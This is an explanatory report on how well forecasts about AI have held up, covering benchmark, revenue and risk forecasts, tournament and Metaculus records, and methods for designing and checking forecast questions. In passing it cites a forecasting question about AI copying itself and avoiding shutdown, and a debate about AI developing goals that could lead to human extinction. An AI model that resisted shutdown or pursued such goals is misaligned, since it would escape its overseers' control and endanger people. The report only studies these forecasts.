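Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, while revenue was nearly twice the forecast, but the contrast looks larger than it is because benchmark scores are percentages. A score cannot exceed 100%, so the 62% forecast for Cybench could never have been too low by a factor of two. That forecast implied that AI would still fail 38% of the tasks, and it failed 18%. The forecast failure rate was therefore off by a factor of 2.1, slightly worse than the factor of 1.9 for revenue.

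Some forecasters also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, which allows a comparison that does not depend on units. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, almost exactly as many as should have. The share was 73% for public concern and only 58% for revenue. This supports the view that revenue was harder to predict, but Cybench, at 70%, did slightly worse than public concern. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the benchmark figure may be a little too high.)

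The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after. With a different mix of early and late answers, the same opinions would have produced a less accurate median.

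Even benchmark questions can be imprecise. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters were partly predicting results on a different test from the one that produced the final score. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, forecasters started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the question resolved on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 had scored only about 19%.

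### Why the forecasts of AI's impact missed

There is little sign that misreading the revenue question was common, though it is one possible reason for the error. The question asked about annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. For a fast-growing company, that is much more than it earned over the past year. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to classify.

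The background information was a bigger problem. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the combined total had reached about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure. The same growth from the December figure would give $21.8 billion, reducing the shortfall from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion. On this calculation, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error, and the rest comes from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

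The biological and chemical risk question was about a disjunctive event. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reached "high" risk if it could either help an expert to develop a novel threat or help someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat. Many forecasters argued that AI would struggle to devise truly novel threats. This was their best argument, and Epoch AI thinks it was right, but it applied only to the first condition, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second. Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would help non-experts, so they had not simply overlooked the second condition.

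This question and the three related ones were about OpenAI's ratings, not the dangers themselves. Some forecasters expected the company to be reluctant to report higher risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so nobody can grade the 40% forecast for persuasion, however persuasive AI was by December. The other three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three ratings by one company are too few to judge accuracy.

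Public concern was the one result that fell far below the forecast. Some forecasters expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems. The question's wording made that difficult, because people can worry about AI and still name the economy or immigration as the most important problem. In the 2023 polls described earlier, half or more of Americans were concerned about AI taking jobs, but a year later, well under 1% named technology as the country's main problem. Rounding may have added to the error, because many forecasters seem to have chosen 1% or 2% without thinking much about fractions of a percent.

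### The 2022 tournament's AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the forecasts of extinction discussed earlier, had 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
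|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result surprised both groups the most, and it also sounds the most like a historic advance. This fits the idea that people underestimate large advances most, but it is a single case.

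It is also hard to say how much these results should count against the superforecasters, because the four outcomes may not have been independent. If they were, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening and the experts' figures about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models could have produced all four together. The chance of all four could then be as high as each group's lowest figure, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the results would favour the experts by a factor of less than four.

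The same tournament participants who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimates do not come from a general reluctance to predict change. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median forecast was 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, but superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

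Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that never predicts a disaster scores very well until one happens, so its success is no reason to trust it on the largest outcomes. Participants' accuracy on these short-range questions also had no clear relation to how much risk they saw by 2100.

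### Older forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus's early record includes errors in both directions. By mid-2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The forecasts implied about 17 yeses, but there were 11. Some developments didn't happen, apparently because nobody tried. In one case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required the system's makers to submit the work to a journal.

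In a Metaculus tournament with prize money, in which 69 of 111 questions had resolved by June 2023, forecasters instead underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts looked unbiased across all the questions together. An overall track record can therefore hide opposite errors on different kinds of question.

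Metaculus' own review covered 152 resolved AI questions on topics ranging from model capabilities to funding and legislation. On dates and quantities, the crowd scored 0.096 (lower is better), far better than the 0.172 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.207, and a simulation showed that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse nearly a quarter of the time because many of the questions were close to toss-ups. The crowd clearly did better than uninformed guessing, but the review did not compare broad questions with narrow ones.

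The Metaculus and tournament forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, whereas AI Digest's forecasters got most of them about right and underestimated revenue instead. These results don't support a fixed rule that benchmarks are easier to predict than effects on the world. Forecasters may have learned from the earlier surprises, or AI Digest may have attracted people who expected faster progress.

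### Forecasts that events overtook

In late 2025, the expert panel LEAP forecast the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

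A reader's comment under the article makes the jump look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by any AI from three to five.

The question was also broader than it looks, because any model could set the record. Suppose ten models each have an independent 14% chance of solving each problem. A given model has only about a 5% chance of solving five or more of the 15, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 39%. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which lowers that figure. Even so, a forecaster who considers how good a typical leading model will be, instead of how well the luckiest one will score, will tend to forecast too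 low.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast results on a test by METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

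So the public's forecast was already too low in May, and the others were within half an hour of the record with more than seven months left in the year. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the year-end figure will probably exceed all three forecasts. As with FrontierMath, some respondents may have known the new result when they answered, while others started from a figure half as large.

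Neither case shows that the panel usually forecasts too low, because the first errors to be reported are always underestimates. A forecast of the year's best score can be proven too low in any month, but it can't be proven too high until the year is over.

### Grading the Millennium Prize forecasts

The panel's 2025 forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems concern a much larger advance. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 (as discussed earlier), and 60% for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

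According to LEAP, many of the experts with low forecasts thought that current AI could not supply the deep new ideas such problems need. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved it in September 2026, slightly later than he had suggested.

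The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a new model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude.

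AI's share of the work is unlikely to be an obstacle under the panel's rules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the proof as the product of an internal AI system. The Riemann proof was more collaborative. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Five specialists would probably accept that as substantial assistance, and only one of the two proofs needs to qualify.

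Official acceptance is the harder requirement. Even after the two-year wait, the institute has "sole discretion" to decide whether mathematicians generally accept a solution (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022). For Navier-Stokes, OpenAI has released both a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. The Riemann proof exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean code, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Several checking programs have confirmed it, so its correctness is settled. But somebody may have to turn it into a paper that people can follow before the two years begin. The institute expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

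To count by the end of 2030, a Navier-Stokes solution must appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028 and win acceptance in the following two years, which is quite possible. The two-year rule left more than three years to find and publish a solution, so some panelists overstated its effect when they argued that it made the 2030 date almost impossible regardless of technical progress.

The experts' median forecast of 10% for 2027 was too high for the question as written, which depends on the institute's verdict (Mayland gave 2%), and apparently too low for the question most readers have in mind, which is whether AI would find a solution. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 if graded on the verdict, which cannot now come in time, and 0.81 if graded on whether AI found a solution. Some experts probably answered one question and some the other, and the median does not represent either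 group well.

The Metaculus question that doesn't require a verdict from the institute had a median date of December 2035, but it could resolve years before the panel's question. The same proof would then make the Metaculus forecast look nearly a decade too late while the panel's question was still unresolved.

### What a fair comparison would need

Few outcomes are known so far, and many of them depend on the same abilities. A model that becomes better at programming will improve on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. FrontierMath, MATH, the Olympiad and the Millennium Prize Problems all depend on mathematical ability. If the errors on five such questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging them is about as informative as averaging 1.7 independent errors (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

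The questions also have very different base rates. The best score on a fixed test can only stay the same or rise, so its direction is easy to predict. Changes in a company's risk rating are much less regular, and a global catastrophe caused by AI has never happened. Almost every forecaster expected another year without one, including those who see a high risk by 2100.

The largest outcomes also tend to have the latest deadlines, which makes the effect of magnitude hard to separate from that of time. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Until then, comparisons will mostly cover modest outcomes and large ones that happened early.

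Most importantly, nobody assigned breadth or magnitude at random. Questions about revenue differ from those about Cybench in subject, units and data quality, and Epoch AI suspects that poorer data partly explains why people did worse at forecasting real-world effects. To isolate the effect of wording, organisers could randomly assign forecasters to different versions of a question about the same test. One group might forecast whether any model will score above 70% on Cybench, another whether any will score above 90%, and a third whether a freely downloadable model will score above 70%.

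With 420 people, each version would get 140 answers. If individual answers typically vary by 15 points, the difference between two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a five-point effect. Some effects would be visible before the year ended. For example, if the group asked about downloadable models gave a higher average than the group asked about any model, the two forecasts would be inconsistent whatever the eventual score, because "any model" includes downloadable ones. Finding out which version produces the most accurate forecasts would take dozens of tests on different subjects, because each test has only one final score, however many people forecast it.

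## Drawing broad conclusions from narrow questions

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, a government would not know whether AI will put people out of work. Questions that organisers can settle cleanly tend to be about scores, revenue or official rulings, while most readers also care about outcomes too broad to settle that way. To use a narrow forecast, readers need to know how much the answer to the narrow question should change their expectations about the broad outcome.

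### Three ways a question can fail

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes three ways in which a question can fail the person who asks it.

- An *ambiguous* question has rules that don't determine the answer, like Metaculus's requirement that an AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem "operating independently".
- A *misaligned* question has clear rules about the wrong thing, like Polymarket's question about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, which relied on the websites of two prize projects.
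- An *uncompelling* question doesn't interest forecasters. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, wrote one that resolves yes if AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from a national election, or meet any of several similar conditions. The subject matters, but volunteers may not want to study the thresholds. The researchers suspect that such questions attract fewer forecasters, though they had not tested this.

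Removing ambiguity from a question's rules can worsen their misalignment with its intended meaning, because precise rules leave the resolver no room to correct a result that doesn't fit that meaning. If a trusted arbiter can follow the intended meaning instead, forecasters have to predict how the arbiter will rule.

Gil points out that misalignment between a question's resolution rules and what the asker wants to know can hurt either the asker or the forecasters. Forecasters who read carefully enough to notice the mismatch predict how the rules will resolve the question, so the asker gets a forecast of the wrong event. Those who miss it forecast the event the asker cares about, but lose points.

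### How much one answer should change another

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Some earlier warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the forecaster will raise the estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, will lower it to 5%. These numbers fit together, because

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The estimates a forecaster would hold after each possible answer to a narrow question, weighted by the probability of that answer, must average to the forecaster's current estimate. A forecaster who expected to hold a higher estimate after learning the answer would have a reason to raise it now.

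One way to value the warning sign is by how much it should improve the forecaster's Brier score on the catastrophe. Without it, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With it, the expected score is

0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.08

Checking for the warning sign reduces the expected penalty by 11%. The sign would triple the estimated risk from 10% to 30%, but four times out of five it won't appear, and the estimate will fall only to 5%. A much more alarming sign can be worth less if it is unlikely to appear. Checking for a sign that has a 1% chance of appearing and would raise the estimate to 60% reduces the penalty by only 2.8%.

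This kind of measure is called the *value of information*. McCaslin and colleagues use a version based on the logarithmic score. If U is the outcome that matters and C is the narrower event, then

value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far the forecast moves from b to a. They then divide by the largest possible value, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning whether U itself happens. In the example this comes to 0.044 / 0.325, or about 14%.

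### Questions from interviews

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether experts could supply more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate a lot. Most did this for three successive dates, which produced a simple tree of conditional forecasts.

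A separate team turned the answers into 75 forecast questions. They adjusted thresholds so that neither yes nor no was almost certain, because a question whose answer everyone already knows has no value. They could also change a question's breadth by joining conditions. Using "and" can combine several weak signals into a strong one but makes a yes less likely, while using "or" covers more cases but makes each yes less informative.

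Eight superforecasters (one without the official title but with a comparable record) first screened the questions, spending about a minute on each. They then gave more careful answers to 13 of the interview questions and to ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that difference (p = 0.10).

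The interview questions were nine times as informative as the platform questions, but still not very informative. The average interview question for 2030 would remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with about 0.1% for the average platform question. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because most of them had passed a screening for informativeness, partly by the same superforecasters, whereas the researchers picked the platform questions for their popularity. People may enjoy forecasting whether AI will make films without thinking that the answer would help them predict extinction.

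One person's answers can dominate such small samples. The top question for 2030, about frozen assets and elections, had an average value of 3.55%. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives the question a value of 25% on the study's measure. The values from the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That 25% would be about 5% if the measure used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. When the outcome is rare, the ranking of questions can depend on the formula.

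Eleven experts worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average they gave extinction a 17% chance, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters, and the two groups found different questions informative. The question of whether the world will still lack an aligned general AI in 2070, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, had an information value of 14.7% for the experts and 0.4% for the superforecasters. Only four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

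All these values are forecasters' predictions of how they will change their minds. Researchers can first test these predictions when the 2030 questions resolve, by asking the same forecasters again.

### A disagreement that one question could not close

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would bring opposing camps closer to agreement on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 domain experts worried about AI worked with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters.

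After eight weeks, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these changes were not all due to the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best short-term questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

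Arithmetic limits how much a narrow question can be expected to reduce disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an outcome a 20% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and both think a test is equally likely to come out either way. One result would move the worried forecaster to 30% and the sceptic to 1.8%, and the other would move them to 10% and 0.2%. The gap between them would go from 19 points to either 28.2 or 9.8, which still averages 19.

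The average gap can shrink only if the two expect different results. For example, the worried forecaster might give the result an 80% chance, and move their long-term forecast to 22.5% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The sceptic might give it a 20% chance, and move to 3% or 0.5%. If the true chance is 50%, the gap shrinks from 19 points to an average of 14.5, because one of them is likely to be surprised. A short-term question therefore works best when people disagree about the distant future because they disagree about the next few years.

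Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about how often AI would then develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Little of this can be observed by 2030.

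The groups did listen to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

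The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The median was 40% among those concerned about AI risk and 30% among the "sceptics". Because the question changed both the deadline and the range of outcomes, the answers don't show how much each change mattered. They do show that the sceptics mainly doubted that a particular disaster would happen this century, which readers could easily mistake for confidence that AI will turn out well.

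### Which scenario, or what it would do

Economists who disagree about AI and growth could be disagreeing about the technology or about the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey to separate these two kinds of disagreement for their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Sixty-nine economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed it between October 2025 and February 2026.

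Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They then forecast the American economy overall and in each scenario. Economists gave slow progress an average probability of 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Their median forecast for annual growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid.

The researchers fitted a curve to each person's forecasts, pooled the curves, and then divided the total variance into four parts to find the sources of the spread. The table shows the results for economists' forecasts of growth and of labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

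| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

People disagreed far more about AI's effects than about the pace of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), who attributes the dispute mainly to different expectations about AI itself.

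The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7% and 20%, a range of about 13 points. But they expected rapid progress to raise annual growth by only about one percentage point compared with the other scenarios, so moving across that whole range changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Their forecasts of growth if progress is rapid vary much more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

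The result therefore depends on who answered. If every respondent had thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about its probability would have changed the overall forecast by more than three points. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate.

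The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, so the calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The middle half of economists put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%. Since their median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, merging the two probably accounts for only one or two of the 16 points. People may also have imagined different AI when they read the same scenario. Their written reasons suggest that those who departed from the text mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

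The last two rows of the table add up to about 5% for growth, so learning whether AI progress had been rapid would remove only that share of the variance in these economists' forecasts. In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the 10% in the main sample, but the median growth forecast was the same 2.5%. If these economists are right, even excellent forecasts of what AI can do will do little to help predict growth in the next few years.

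### Asking several questions instead of one

Asking the same question with different thresholds shows how quickly the probability falls as the outcome gets larger. Several of the interview questions are about deaths caused by AI: at least 100 by 2050, at least 1,000 by 2040, and more than a million by 2050. But the answers can't be compared directly because the deadlines and other conditions differ. For example, the 100-death question also counts $1 billion of damage, while the million-death question requires a panel to find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk. If only the number of deaths changed, readers could see whether a forecast was mostly about accidents or mostly about catastrophes.

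Each extra threshold takes time, and Gil warns that more questions leave forecasters with less attention for each one. The list can also influence the answers by suggesting which sizes are normal. Adding thresholds won't help if the series measures the wrong thing, such as deaths when the reader is worried about a permanent loss of control.

Randomly assigning forecasters to different wordings shows how much the phrasing matters, but it takes many people. If an organiser splits a panel in half, the difference between the two averages has twice the standard error of the whole panel's average, so measuring the effect of a wording as precisely as an ordinary average takes four times as many people. Suppose the 29 AI experts who forecast the probability of extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had been split into two groups, and that their answers had a standard deviation of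 15 points. The difference would have had a standard error of 5.6 points, larger than their median forecast of 3%. Comparing wordings also can't detect an error that all of them cause, however large the experiment.

Organisers can also ask about the target event and the resolution criteria separately. Suppose somebody gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most remote office work by 2030. If it can, they see a 30% chance that it will meet a particular question's rules, and if it can't, a 1% chance. Their forecast for the question should be

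0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1% = 18.4%

If the same person answers 45% when asked the question directly, they probably answered its title. This check takes three more judgements per question. Organisers also can't reward accuracy on a target event that has no agreed test, so the 60% may still reflect wishful thinking or different readings of "most remote office work". Gil suggests asking about several measurable stand-ins for the target. Several give more information than one, but they may all omit the same thing.

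### Checking answers against the rules of probability

Some errors are detectable as soon as people answer. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance and a warning sign has a 20% chance, the chance of catastrophe after the warning sign can't be more than 50%, because 20% × 50% is already the full 10%. McCaslin and colleagues' survey software prompted forecasters to revise answers that broke this limit, and they often struggled at first to stay within it.

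An answer can pass this check without matching what the person believes. Somebody who gives a 45% chance if the warning sign appears is implying a chance of only 1.25% if it doesn't. The survey asked only for the first number, so it would be worth showing people the second.

Karger and colleagues checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that forecasts for the scenarios were consistent with the overall forecast. They wrote to people whose answers failed and let them revise, but the revisions made little difference to the group's forecasts. This is reassuring about the published figures, though these checks can't detect an error shared by the whole panel.

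A demanding check can also change the forecast. In a follow-up to the interview study, seven superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of yes and no on four questions. The probabilities had to total 100%, and a form showed each person the extinction risk their answers implied. The average risk was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two people had roughly quadrupled their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or the exercise itself could explain the increase. Support theory would predict that the exercise raises estimates, because it spells out ways the disaster could happen.

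Researchers can run these checks more easily on language models, because a model can answer each related question without seeing its other answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured how much money a trader could make from an AI forecaster's contradictions. For example, if a model gave both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, the trader could bet against both and profit whoever won. Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency is therefore a useful early sign of accuracy for questions that won't resolve for years, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model could consistently give every AI disaster a probability of zero and still be wrong.

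Language models can also write questions, and most of those tested by Bosse and colleagues resolved clearly. That doesn't show whether the answers would be informative about a broader outcome. McCaslin and colleagues, whose own method was very labour-intensive, suggest using language models to reduce the work of interviewing experts and filtering questions.

Their study also shows how such shortcuts can go wrong. To save the worried experts' time, five colleagues who knew those experts' views well screened the questions first. For the 2030 questions, the colleagues' ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' later ratings. The experts' second most informative question for 2030 was one the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. With only four or five experts per question, these results could be due to chance. But anyone who uses AI to choose questions on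 experts' behalf should show the experts some of the questions it rejects.
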